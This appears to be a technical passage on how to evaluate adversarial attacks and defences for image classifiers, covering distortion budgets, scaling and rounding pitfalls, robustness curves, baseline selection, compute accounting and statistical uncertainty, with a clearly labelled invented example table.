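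Robust accuracy can only fall as the distortion budget ε grows, so a figure can't be interpreted without its budget. In the study by Risse and colleagues, one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 62% accuracy at ε = 1/255, 32% at 4/255 and 8% at 8/255. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) warn in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* that their results for the PubDef defence aren't comparable with those in its original paper, because they attacked it with a budget of 16/255 and its designers used 4/255.

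Accuracies measured at different budgets can still be compared if the network with the higher accuracy was tested at the larger budget. Suppose one network keeps 60% accuracy at 8/255 and another keeps 55% at 4/255, and both figures are close to the true worst-case accuracy. The first network must also keep at least 60% at 4/255, so it is more robust at that budget. If the 60% had been measured at 4/255 and the 55% at 8/255, the figures would not show which network was more robust at either budget.

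### Errors of scale

The same number can stand for very different budgets, depending on how a program stores its images. A tester who wants a budget of 8 levels can end up with any of these:

| Setting in the code | Range of the values it applies to | Actual budget in levels |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0 to 1 | 8 |
| 0.03 | 0 to 1 | 7.65 |
| 8/255 | −1 to 1 | 4 |
| 8/255 | normalised ImageNet values | about 1.8 |
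| 8/255 | 0 to 255 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 0 to 1 | no limit |

It is easy to apply the budget ε to normalised inputs by mistake. Many ImageNet networks expect colour values with the dataset's mean subtracted and the result divided by its standard deviation, which is about 0.225 on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of ε in the normalised input changes the picture by only about 0.225·ε. The attack has less than a quarter of its intended budget, so the defence looks much better than it is.

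Saving an adversarial example as an ordinary image file rounds its values to whole levels, which matters most at small budgets. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner report that rounding rarely affects FGSM at ε = 0.1, or about 25 levels. The attack they introduce in that paper makes much smaller perturbations, which rounding can undo, so they counted successes only after rounding. When they needed to restore an attack that rounding had undone, they searched nearby whole-number images by changing one value at a time.

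*Walking on the Edge* (2019) explains that an attack minimizing the perturbation ends just past the class boundary, so rounding can push the image back across it. *DMS* (2024) proposes using the gradient to decide whether to round each fractional pixel value up or down.

Huang and colleagues used an ℓ∞ budget of 0.375/255, which is less than half of one 8-bit intensity level. If the clean image's pixel values are whole levels, rounding to the nearest level erases such a perturbation completely. The results still describe the encoders, but saving those adversarial examples as ordinary 8-bit files would remove the perturbations.

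Rounding to whole pixel levels can also push a change over the budget. TRADES used ε = 0.031 on CIFAR-10, which is 7.9 levels. A value that moves by the full 7.9 rounds to a change of 8, slightly over the limit. Truncating instead turns an increase of 7.9 into 7 and a decrease of 7.9 into 8.

Resizing after the attack is harder to account for. Suppose a program halves an image's width and height by averaging each square of four pixels. Changes of 8, −8, 8 and −8 to those pixels average to zero, while a change of 8 to all four still averages to 8. So when two perturbations have the same ε, one can reach the network at full strength while the other cancels out. A tester should attack the image at the size the network receives, or include the resizing when computing the gradient.

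Larger budgets leave more room for such losses. Zhao and colleagues tested defences that randomly resize images or reduce the number of colour levels. These defences are known to work against white-box attacks that make much smaller changes and are not adapted to them, but they generally failed to stop transfer attacks at ε = 16.

Most of these mistakes show up when you subtract the clean images from the saved adversarial ones and look at the largest difference.

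### Equal in one norm, unequal in another

Two perturbations with the same ℓ∞ norm can have very different ℓ2 norms. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 colour values. Changing every value by 10 levels gives an ℓ2 norm of 10 × √150,528, or about 3,880, which is nearly twice the ℓ2 budget of 2,000 in the original universal-perturbation paper. Changing a single value by 10 levels gives the same ℓ∞ norm but an ℓ2 norm of 10.

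A pattern with an ℓ2 norm of 2,000 could change every value by about 5 levels, 40,000 values by 10, or only 61 values by the full 255. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets are each about 4% of the image's norm of the same type, but a pattern that changes every value by the full ℓ∞ budget has an ℓ2 norm almost 8% of the image's.

Other customary pairs don't match either. The ℓ2 budgets in the first two rows are the reference values in Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, and all norms are on the scale from 0 to 1:

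| Setting | ℓ∞ budget | ℓ2 norm if every value changes by that much | Customary ℓ2 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet, robust networks | 4/255 | 6.09 | 3.0 |
| ImageNet, universal perturbations | 10/255 | 15.2 | 7.8 |

Sign attacks tend to fill the ℓ∞ budget because they move even unimportant values by the full step size and the loss does not penalize larger changes. Momentum strengthens this tendency.

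Zhao and colleagues measured how much 24 attacks changed images at ε = 16. One of their measures, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), converts to a root-mean-square change of 255/10^(PSNR/20) levels, which is 10.0 for PGD, 14.6 for MI-FGSM and 15.7 for CDA, a network that generates perturbations. The mean squared error of MI-FGSM was therefore about twice that of PGD under the same budget.

An attack that stops at its first success, or that looks for the smallest perturbation, has no such tendency. Even a sign attack often doesn't need all of its distortion. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty on the largest pixel change. In practice, the method keeps a second variable, which grows where the perturbation is large, and subtracts it from the next step. A pixel's change then stays at the edge of the budget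 only if the attack's direction keeps pushing it there.

With this change, MI-FGSM's average success rate at 16/255 rose from 42.9% to 44.2%, while the root-mean-square change fell from 11.5 levels to 8.6. In most of the tests, both versions still changed at least one value by the full ε, so their perturbations had the same ℓ∞ norm.

### How visible is the same ε?

The transfer attacks disturbed the images more than PGD did on almost every measure that Zhao and colleagues used. They also showed 3,000 pairs of adversarial images to ten graduate students, who judged the images from generator networks to be the worst in quality.

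The measures sometimes rank the same attack differently. RFA, an attack built on an adversarially trained surrogate, had the second-worst PSNR of the 24 attacks but the best structural similarity, which measures how well an image keeps its local patterns. Attacks that transferred better also didn't always distort the image more. The diverse inputs attack transferred best of the five attacks that alter the input, but its scores were very close to PGD's on four of the five measures.

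People can find one attack far easier to spot than another at the same ε. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), a study of attacks on models that handle both images and text, ten participants saw 40 adversarial images, ten from each of four attacks at ε = 16. The researchers told them that exactly half were perturbed, though all 40 were, and asked them to pick those 20. They picked 84% of one attack's images, 54% of another's, and about 30% of each of the other two. Because they had to pick 20 of the 40, the average was fixed at 50%, so these numbers rank the attacks but don't measure how visible any of them is.

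A second test in the same study mixed 25 clean images with 25 from one of the harder-to-spot attacks. Participants flagged 42% of the adversarial images at ε = 16 and 27.4% at ε = 8. They also recognised fewer of the clean images at ε = 8, so guessing may explain part of the drop.

Dai and colleagues dispute the conclusion that stronger transfer attacks are more visible. At 16/255, PGD succeeded on average on only about 32% of images, even with the surrogate included. When they varied ε from 2/255 to 32/255, stronger attacks reached 32% at much smaller budgets, where their images scored better than PGD's on the reported image-quality measures. On this view, PGD's images look clean at 16/255 mainly because the attack has such a low success rate.

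This is a fair correction, and matching success rates is the better way to compare attacks for stealth. But it assumes the attacker can choose ε to suit the target. In a real transfer attack, the attacker can't see how often the images fool the target, and may use a large ε to be safe. The evidence also rests on computed measures of quality, which Dai and colleagues accept are no substitute for human judgement.

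Another option is to match visibility directly. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) asked participants whether pairs of images were the same or different. It tested several kinds of perturbation, including ℓ∞, ℓ2 and slight warping, at three sizes each to find bounds at which people notice each kind about equally often.

### Robustness curves can cross

A robustness curve shows robust accuracy at every ε rather than at a single value. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, 2019) proposed it to separate the analysis of a network from the choice of a threshold. The ranking of two networks depends on the choice of ε only if their curves cross.

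Risse and colleagues found crossings among small CIFAR-10 networks. The table converts their error rates into robust accuracy:

| Training | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Provable training (KW) | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Large-margin and adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Large-margin training for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

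Adversarial training is the best method at 1/255 but the worst of the four robust methods at 8/255, where it trails the method in the last row by only one point. All three budgets are within the range that CIFAR-10 papers use.

The robustness ranking of two classifiers can reverse any number of times as the budget changes. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two disjoint finite sets of budgets, there is a dataset and a pair of classifiers such that the first classifier is more robust at every budget in one set and the second at every budget in the other. Testing at a few budgets therefore cannot rule out a reversal at others. Because the theorem concerns constructed data, it does not show that reversals are common.

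Testing at a single ε also encourages researchers to train networks for that ε. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the robustness curves of two networks changed slope at about the ε used in training. Training may have moved the class boundaries only just beyond that distance. Risse and colleagues checked 22 robustness papers from major conferences in 2019 and 2020 and found that 12 reported results for only one ε.

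### Minimum-norm attacks

PGD searches for an adversarial example within a fixed distance ε of each image. A minimum-norm attack, such as DeepFool, searches for the nearest adversarial example and returns its distance d from the image. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of images with d greater than ε, so one run of a minimum-norm attack gives the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε.

Suppose the distances for four images are 3, 5, 9 and 15 levels. Robust accuracy is 100% for budgets below 3, 75% from 3 up to 5, 50% from 5 up to 9, 25% from 9 up to 15, and 0% from 15 up. An image that the network already misclassifies has a distance of zero.

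A fixed-budget attack can produce the same kind of curve through a binary search over ε, as Dong, Fu and colleagues did in their benchmark. If the attack succeeds on an image at 16 levels, the tester tries 8, then 12 if 8 fails, and so on. Four runs after the first success narrow the distance to within one level. The method assumes that an attack that succeeds at one budget also succeeds at every larger one. A perfect attack would, but FGSM can overshoot, so the tester should keep the smallest perturbation that worked.

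An attack that searches for the smallest perturbation may not find it. On the network from Mądry's group, the median distance was 0.030 with I-FGSM and binary search, and 0.040 with DeepFool. At 8/255, the network's accuracy was 48.3% under I-FGSM and 56.5% under DeepFool. On an undefended network, I-FGSM's median distance was 0.002, about half a pixel intensity level, so rounding could remove much of the perturbation.

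Scionis and colleagues adapted Auto-PGD to avoid repeated runs. Their version starts from an estimate of the distance to the boundary, then shrinks the budget towards the smallest perturbation found so far after each success and expands it after each failure.

### A ranking without a chosen ε

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues proposed replacing the single ε with the area under the robustness curve. With ρ(ε) for robust accuracy at ε, they define

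AUREC = ∫ ρ(ε) dε, from ε = 0 up to a stated limit.

If the limit is at least as large as every distance, this area is the average distance. In the four-image example, the area is 3 × 1 + 2 × 0.75 + 4 × 0.5 + 6 × 0.25 = 8, which is also the average of 3, 5, 9 and 15.

To score an attack, they use the attack optimality index from an earlier benchmark, AttackBench:

AOI = (ρ(0)·ε_min − AUREC of the attack) / (ρ(0)·ε_min − AUREC of the best combination)

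The best combination takes the smallest distance that any attack in a fixed pool found for each image, and its curve reaches zero at the budget ε_min. An attack that did no damage would leave an area of ρ(0)·ε_min. If the four distances are the best in the pool, this area is 15 and the best combination removes 7 of it. An attack that finds distances of 4, 5, 9 and 16 removes 6.75 up to the budget of 15, so its index is 6.75/7, or 96%.

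The defence optimality index (DOI) compares a network with an imaginary best defence, whose distance for each image is the largest among all the networks tested. The DOI is the network's AUREC divided by that of the imaginary defence. Because the limit exceeds every distance, this equals the network's average distance divided by the imaginary defence's average distance.

Scionis and colleagues chose their combinations of attacks on 17 of the study's 30 robust networks and tested the combinations on the other 13, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet. With 12,000 queries per image, the combinations' AOI matched or exceeded AutoAttack's on all 13 under the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute pixel changes), on 12 under ℓ2 and on 10 under ℓ∞. The ℓ∞ lead is slim, at an average of 99.57% against 99.23%, and some of it could be because they had to reconstruct AutoAttack's curve from ten budgets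 joined by straight lines. At the customary ℓ∞ budgets, AutoAttack was ahead by 0.2 points on average.

Rankings changed considerably with ε. Across the budgets tested, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks shifted by at least five places under ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet networks shifted by at least two under ℓ∞. But Scionis and colleagues saw only one pair of ℓ∞ curves cross beyond the usual budget, so the case against using a single ε is weaker for ℓ∞ than it appears from the number of networks that shifted.

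The new index, DOI, changes the order at the top. The ImageNet network I3 ranked first at ε = 4/255, with 54.1% robust accuracy, but fourth by DOI. On CIFAR-10, the network with the highest DOI ranked third at ε = 8/255 and in the bottom half under each of the other three norms. No summary over ε can correct for the choice of norm.

Researchers who use the DOI still have to decide which budgets matter, because an average distance gives every budget equal weight. A network with distances of 1, 1, 1 and 45 has a higher average than the network with distances of 3, 5, 9 and 15 (12 against 8), although it gets only one image in four right at ε = 2. Scionis and colleagues therefore advise looking at the curve as well as the area. Their pool also contains only white-box attacks that use gradients, so networks with masked gradients would score too well.

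### In defence of one ε

A single budget is the right test when it matches a real limit on the attacker. If an attacker can change each pixel value by at most 8 levels, accuracy at 8/255 is the relevant measure, and robustness at 20/255 is irrelevant. Defences are also built for particular budgets. A network trained for 8/255 may lose some accuracy at 1/255 as a result, and an average over all budgets could penalise it for that loss even if it performs well at 8/255.

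A fixed-budget attack also takes less computation, because it can stop as soon as it finds any adversarial example within ε, while a minimum-norm attack has to keep looking for a smaller one. On the 13 held-out networks under ℓ∞, AutoAttack used between 192 and 6,691 queries per image, with the fewest on the weakest networks. The strongest combination in *Adversarial Frontiers* has a budget of 12,000. Risse and colleagues, who want curves to become standard, concede that computing them for leading networks and large datasets takes a great deal of computation.

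To reduce computation, Scionis and colleagues suggest testing a new defence with 4,000 queries first. More queries can only lower its curve, so if that curve already lies below the full curve of an established defence, the tester can reject the new one.

A shared ε makes a public ranking possible because all results are measured under the same distortion limit. Rankings can also be based on distance. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), the TRADES paper, reports that the Adversarial Vision Challenge at NeurIPS 2018 scored defences by the average ℓ2 distance needed to fool them. The paper's entry won among about 2,000 submissions. A distance score depends on how well the attack minimises distance for every image, whereas a fixed-budget score only requires the attack to find one successful perturbation within ε for each image.

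For most papers, testing at the customary budget plus one smaller and one larger is a sensible compromise. Three budgets were enough to reveal the reversals among the small CIFAR-10 networks, and took about three times as much computation as one.

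## Comparing a new attack with the baselines

A new attack's success rate is hard to interpret without a baseline run under the same conditions. A fair comparison fixes the threat model, baseline, norm, ε, images, amount of computation and settings, and reports the uncertainty. A mistake in any of these can make the weaker attack look stronger.

Many of the best-documented mistakes come from DEEPSEC, a platform published by Ling and colleagues in 2019 that ran 16 attacks against 13 defences. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, Carlini (2019) checked the platform's versions of four attacks and one defence and found at least one significant flaw in each.

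### State the threat

The tester first has to state what the attacker knows, what the attacker may change and what counts as success. Otherwise a result from one setting can pass for a result from another. In DEEPSEC, Ling and colleagues described their tests as white-box, but they ran transfer tests, building every adversarial example on an undefended network and then trying it on the defended ones. This led them to conclude that all the defences were more or less effective, even though the best attacks of the time reduced most of them to 0% accuracy.

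A paper about a new attack would make the same mistake if it ranked the attacks by how well they transfer and presented this as a ranking of white-box strength, which would put I-FGSM below FGSM.

### Choose the baseline that fits

A claim about a white-box attack under an ℓ∞ budget needs a comparison with Auto-PGD, which the new attack must outperform, and with I-FGSM, which shows how much a simple method already achieves. A transfer claim needs a comparison with at least MI-FGSM, and a universal attack needs one with the averaged sign attack with momentum. Wang and colleagues attribute many of the mistaken claims of better transfer to missing baselines.

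Another baseline nearly always worth running is the new attack without its new component. *TransferBench* (Brau, 2025) made this comparison for attacks that build an adversarial example on several surrogates and then refine it by querying the target. Across 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the refinement brought little or no benefit over baselines without it, which contradicts earlier claims and means that most of the attacks' success came from the surrogates.

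The baseline also has to include earlier attacks on the same defence. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a defence's designers claimed 99% accuracy, and a later attack cut its accuracy to 80%. A new attack that cuts it to 85% beats the original paper's figure but not the best known result.

### Fix the norm and the budget

DEEPSEC gave each defence an average score over attacks designed for different norms. Carlini explains that a score of 60% would mean an attacker fails 60% of the time after picking a norm at random (ℓ∞ half of the time, ℓ2 45% of the time and ℓ0, the number of changed values, 5% of the time) and then a random attack for that norm. No attacker would choose attacks this way. DEEPSEC also measured every attack in every norm, although each attack minimises only one, so an ℓ2 attack could look bad because its perturbations had a large ℓ∞ norm.

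The budget can also be too large to show which attack is stronger. DEEPSEC tested ℓ∞ budgets of up to 0.6, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. At 0.5 or above, every working attack should succeed on nearly every image, so any difference between two attacks reflects a fault in one of them. DEEPSEC's results show such a fault, since on MNIST the attacker succeeded less often at 0.6 than at 0.2.

### Fix the images

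Both attacks should run on the same images, with the same rule for which images count. DEEPSEC reported that a single step towards the least likely class fooled a PGD-trained network 39% of the time, while the iterated version fooled it only 16.3%. That would overturn the earlier finding that the iterated version is much stronger.

The two rates have different denominators. DEEPSEC tested an example on the defended network only if it had fooled the undefended one. The single-step attack fooled the undefended network on 134 of 1,000 images, and the iterated attack on all 1,000. So the single-step attack fooled the defended network on about 52 images and the iterated attack on 163. If the other 866 single-step examples had been tested and had all failed, as most of them probably would have, the single-step rate would have been about 5%.

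Comparisons also need a rule for images that the network mislabels before the attack. In *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability*, Liu and Wang (2025) count an attack as successful if the predicted label changes, so their "attack success rate" is a fooling rate. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues counts every wrong label as a success. Rates from the two papers therefore cannot safely be compared, particularly for robust networks, which make more mistakes on clean images. The simplest remedy is to keep only images that every network in the test labels correctly before the attack, and to report how many there are.

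### Count the gradients

I-FGSM with ten steps computes ten gradients. A new attack that also takes ten steps, but averages in gradients from 20 sampled points at each step, computes 10 × (1 + 20) = 210 gradients, as VMI-FGSM does. At two queries per gradient, the new attack uses 420 queries and I-FGSM uses 20. If the new attack performs better, the reason may be a better method or only that it computes 21 times as many gradients.

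A tester can equalise the cost in several ways:

- Give the baseline 210 gradients. In a white-box test, I-FGSM could take 210 steps, or PGD could take 42 steps from each of five random starts. It is worth trying both, because a long run may only repeat itself.
- Cut the new attack down. With one sampled gradient per step and five steps, it computes ten gradients.
- Plot success against the number of gradients for both attacks. This takes the most work but also shows whether the curves cross.

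Extra steps are a poor use of gradients in a transfer test, as an experiment by Liu and Wang shows. Their method, LI-Boost, shifts the perturbation but not the image by a few pixels in random directions, and averages the gradients from 30 shifted copies. Ten steps therefore take 300 gradients. They built examples on a ResNet-50 at ε = 16/255 and gave MI-FGSM 300 steps so that it used the same number of gradients. The extra steps lowered MI-FGSM's success rate on Inception v3 from 34.5% to 30.4%, while adding LI-Boost raised it to 45.3%.

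The test shows that the gain doesn't come from the number of gradients alone. But a fair baseline is the best existing attack that uses no more gradients than the new one, and MI-FGSM was a weak choice because it is known to get worse in long runs. VMI-FGSM would have been a better choice, since it needs only 210 gradients and reached 54.4% on Inception v3 in the same paper. Over all 18 networks it averaged 44.4%, against 37.9% for MI-FGSM with LI-Boost. Liu and Wang mainly offer LI-Boost as an addition to other attacks, and it raised VMI-FGSM's average to 55.6%, but their test with equal numbers of gradients doesn't cover that combination.

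An attack's running time can grow much more slowly than the number of gradients it computes. Adding LI-Boost to MI-FGSM multiplied the number of gradients by 30 but the running time by only eight, from 0.37 to 2.97 seconds per image, probably because a graphics processor can handle many shifted copies at once. Papers should therefore report both measures. For an attack that stops at its first success, they should also report the maximum number of gradients allowed and the average number used.

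Accounting for computation is more important when judging whether a new attack contains a better idea than when testing a defence. Almost any attack can gain something from more computation, so a better result doesn't necessarily show a better idea. When testing a defence, the tester should use the strongest attack available, however much computation it needs, because hardly any realistic attacker can run 100 steps but not 1,000, as Carlini and colleagues point out.

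A universal perturbation is computed once and then applied to any number of images, so its computation should be reported separately. The averaged sign attack, with 20 passes through 10,000 images, computes 200,000 gradients. That is 200 gradients per image for a test set of 1,000 images, but only four per image for 50,000. Ten-step I-FGSM always computes ten per image, so the two attacks use the same number of gradients at 20,000 images. Because the per-image figure depends on how many images the attacker plans to perturb, a paper should use separate columns for the gradients computed once and the gradients computed for each further image, which are zero for a universal perturbation. Two universal attacks can be compared by giving both the same number of gradients for the one-off computation.

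### AttackBench

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) is the largest comparison of attacks under a common compute limit. It covers 102 implementations of about 20 attacks, taken from six public libraries and from the attacks' original code. It reports 815 experiments, but its subtotals, 510 on CIFAR-10 and 140 on ImageNet, add up to only 650.

AttackBench tested attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks, including one undefended network in each group. It used the whole CIFAR-10 test set and 5,000 ImageNet validation images. It stores a hash of every image so that someone who adds an attack later can confirm that it ran on the same images.

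Each attack could make at most 2,000 queries per image, enough for 1,000 steps with one forward and one backward pass each. AttackBench enforces the limit without changing the attacks' code by wrapping the network in a layer that counts the passes. Once an attack has used up its queries, the layer returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack can keep running but gets no more useful information. The layer also saves the best adversarial example that has passed through it.

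For attacks with a fixed budget, such as I-FGSM, Cinà and colleagues looked for the smallest successful ε by binary search, trying ten values per image. That left I-FGSM about 100 steps per value.

These are some of the ℓ∞ results on CIFAR-10. The score is the optimality index, averaged over the five networks.

| Attack | Source of the code | Score | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
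| Targeted Auto-PGD | original | 97.6% | 629 | 584 |
| Auto-PGD | original | 97.5% | 775 | 755 |
| I-FGSM | Foolbox | 94.6% | 999 | 989 |
| PGD | AdvLib | 93.2% | 1,000 | 990 |
| Auto-PGD | ART | 77.5% | 1,037 | 504 |
| FGSM | five libraries | 62.9% | 40 | 20 |
| DeepFool | Foolbox | 46.8% | 129 | 128 |

On average, I-FGSM comes within three points of the best attack, targeted Auto-PGD. Most of that gap comes from one network, whose defence keeps only the largest activations in each layer and so masks its gradients. I-FGSM scored 83.5% there and targeted Auto-PGD 94.7%. On the other four networks, I-FGSM averaged 97.5% and targeted Auto-PGD 98.3%, and I-FGSM was ahead on one of them. A plain sign attack with enough steps is thus a strong baseline on networks with usable gradients, and beating it only on a network with masked gradients does not show that a new attack is better in general.

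FGSM's score takes more care to interpret because AttackBench limits how many queries an attack can make but doesn't require every attack to make the same number. FGSM used 60 of its 2,000 allowed queries because it can't use more. Targeted Auto-PGD, on the other hand, beat I-FGSM with about 40% fewer queries.

### A baseline is a program with settings

The table lists Auto-PGD twice, with scores 20 points apart. The version in the ART library makes five random starts by default, while the original makes one. Under a query limit, the extra starts use up the queries at the first few values of ε and leave none for smaller ones. Under the ℓ1 norm, the same difference in the number of starts cut the score from 90.9% to about 26%.

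The gap was even wider on ImageNet. Under the ℓ∞ norm, Auto-PGD scored 97% in the AdvLib library and 39.1% in its original code. Cinà and colleagues note that AdvLib uses the DLR loss by default and the original uses cross-entropy. The different losses are a likely cause, but they didn't swap them to check. On CIFAR-10, the two implementations scored within seven points of each other on every network, so something else may have contributed.

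PGD varies between libraries too. These are its ℓ∞ scores on two of the CIFAR-10 networks:

| Library | Undefended network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| ART | 77.4% | 96.8% |
| DeepRobust | 86.0% | 97.9% |
| TorchAttacks | 88.6% | 97.8% |
| Foolbox | 95.4% | 94.6% |
| AdvLib | 96.9% | 95.9% |

The two libraries that did best on the undefended network did worst on the robust one. The default step size is a plausible cause. A fixed step that suits a budget of 8/255 is far too large for the tiny budgets at which an undefended network fails, whereas a step that shrinks with ε works for both. A new attack that scored 90% on the undefended network would beat three of the libraries' versions of PGD and lose to the other two.

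A paper that compares a new attack with PGD has to name the library, its version and the settings, because the baseline is a particular program run with particular settings.

Writing the baseline from scratch is even riskier. DEEPSEC reported that FGSM succeeded on 30.4% of MNIST images at ε = 0.3. When Carlini reimplemented FGSM, it succeeded on 66% on the same network. DEEPSEC's I-FGSM reached 75.6% and its PGD 82.4%, where earlier work had reported 100%. CleverHans already had working versions of these attacks, but DEEPSEC didn't compare its code with them.

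A quick test catches most such faults. Carlini and colleagues advise trying any new attack on networks known to be weak or deliberately broken by the tester. The same test works for the baseline. If an iterative sign attack can't make an undefended network misclassify almost every image at an ordinary ε, it has a bug or bad settings and shouldn't serve as a baseline.

The new attack and the baselines then both need tuning. AttackBench deliberately ran nearly every program with its default settings, so its scores describe what a user gets without tuning, not the best that each attack can do. In a paper about a new attack, default settings are rarely fair to the baseline, because the inventors have usually tried many settings for their own method while the baseline keeps values chosen years earlier for another network. For a fair comparison, every attack should get the same number of tuning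 trials, on images and target networks that are not used in the final test. Cheng and colleagues did not keep tuning and testing separate in this way when they chose their scaling factor.

### Report the uncertainty

A test set is a sample, and another sample would give a slightly different rate. If an attack succeeds on a share p of n images, the 95% interval extends about

1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

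on either side. With 1,000 images and 50% success, this is 1.96 × √(0.25/1,000) = 0.031, or about 3 points. It takes four times as many images to halve the interval. Near 0% or 100% the interval is narrower: at 95% success it is about 1.4 points.

Suppose the baseline succeeds on 50% of 1,000 images and a new attack succeeds on 52% of a different 1,000. Because both rates have sampling error, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 4.4 points on either side, so the 2-point lead could easily be due to chance.

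If both attacks run on the same images, the tester can do much better. Some images are easy to attack and some are hard, and this affects both attacks alike. Images that both attacks fool, or that neither fools, say nothing about which attack is better. Only the disagreements matter. Let b be the number of images that only the new attack fools and c the number that only the baseline fools. The lead is (b − c)/n, and its 95% interval extends about

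1.96 · √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

on either side. Here are two ways to get the same lead of 2 points on 1,000 images:

| Only the new attack succeeds | Only the baseline succeeds | Lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 2 points | ± 1.2 points |
| 220 | 200 | 2 points | ± 4.0 points |

If one attack alone succeeds on 30 images and the other alone on 10, the first attack's lead is very unlikely to be luck. If each disagreement were a coin toss, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 450 tries. If the counts are 220 and 200, the attacks succeed on quite different images, and comparing them image by image hardly helps. Two iterative sign attacks on the same network usually resemble the first case, because they mostly fail on the same hard images.

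Neither interval covers randomness in the attack itself. Carlini ran DEEPSEC's FGSM program 16 times and found a mean success rate of 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. Drawing 1,000 new images for each run would produce a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points, so most of the variation must have another source. If a rival attack varied as much, single runs of the two attacks could differ by almost 19 points by chance. DEEPSEC published no error bars, and Carlini concludes that many of its pairwise comparisons would not be statistically significant. An attack with random starts, or a universal pattern that depends on the order of the images, needs several complete runs, and the paper should report their spread rather than the best result.

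Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing attacks image by image as well as by their averages. Recording each attack's result on every image also provides b and c, so the paired comparison can be made without running any more attacks.

### A sample results table

Everything in the following example is invented, including the attack. This "sampling attack" takes ten steps and averages the gradient at the current image with 20 gradients from nearby points.

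The tester runs untargeted white-box attacks on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and tries the same adversarial examples on a second robust network. Both networks correctly label the 1,000 original test images. The tester tunes each attack with ten trials on 500 other images. The lead in each row is the sampling attack's white-box advantage over that row's attack, calculated from a paired comparison.

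| Attack | Gradients per image | White-box success | Lead of the sampling attack | Transfer success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM, 10 steps | 10 | 44.0% | 4.6 ± 1.4 points | 18.1% |
| I-FGSM, 210 steps | 210 | 45.6% | 3.0 ± 1.2 points | 17.4% |
| MI-FGSM, 10 steps | 10 | 43.2% | 5.4 ± 1.5 points | 19.6% |
| Auto-PGD, 210 steps | 210 | 48.0% | 0.6 ± 1.0 points | 17.9% |
| Averaged universal attack | 200,000 once, then 0 | 2.0% | 46.6 ± 3.1 points | 2.3% |
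| Sampling attack (invented) | 210 | 48.6% | – | 20.4% |

In the top row, the sampling attack leads by 4.6 points, well outside the interval, but it computed 21 times as many gradients. Reporting the lead without the difference in computation would be misleading.

With 210 steps, I-FGSM recovers 1.6 of those points. The remaining lead of 3.0 points is too large to be chance, so the sampling attack uses its gradients better than I-FGSM does.

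Although MI-FGSM is the weakest iterative attack in the white-box column, it is the strongest baseline in the transfer column, where the sampling attack leads it by 0.8 points. If 31 images transferred only with the sampling attack and 23 only with MI-FGSM, the margin of error would be 1.4 points on either side, so the true lead could be zero. The table also omits VMI-FGSM, which is the right baseline for a transfer claim because it uses the same number of gradients as the sampling attack, 210. On this evidence, the paper shouldn't claim better transfer.

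The white-box claim depends on the comparison with Auto-PGD. With equal compute, the sampling attack's success rate is 0.6 percentage points higher. It alone succeeds on 15 images, and Auto-PGD alone succeeds on 9. If each attack were equally likely to be the one that succeeds on each of these 24 images, a split at least this uneven would occur about 31% of the time, so the test does not show that either is stronger. Together the attacks succeed on 49.5% of the images, so running both gives a slightly lower upper bound on robust accuracy than running either alone.

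The universal attack has by far the lowest success rate, as expected on an adversarially trained network, so a lead of 46.6 points over it is not evidence of a strong attack. It is still a useful check on the sampling attack, which in this example succeeded on every image where the universal pattern did. Computing the pattern took 200 gradients per image, which is a lot for a test of this size, but an attacker who used it on a million pictures would need far fewer per picture.

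The last row supports only the claim that, on this network and at this ε, the sampling attack beats I-FGSM with equal compute and roughly matches Auto-PGD. A stronger claim would require tests on several other networks and on more images, since detecting a true lead of 0.6 points would take about 2,600 images at the same rate of disagreement.
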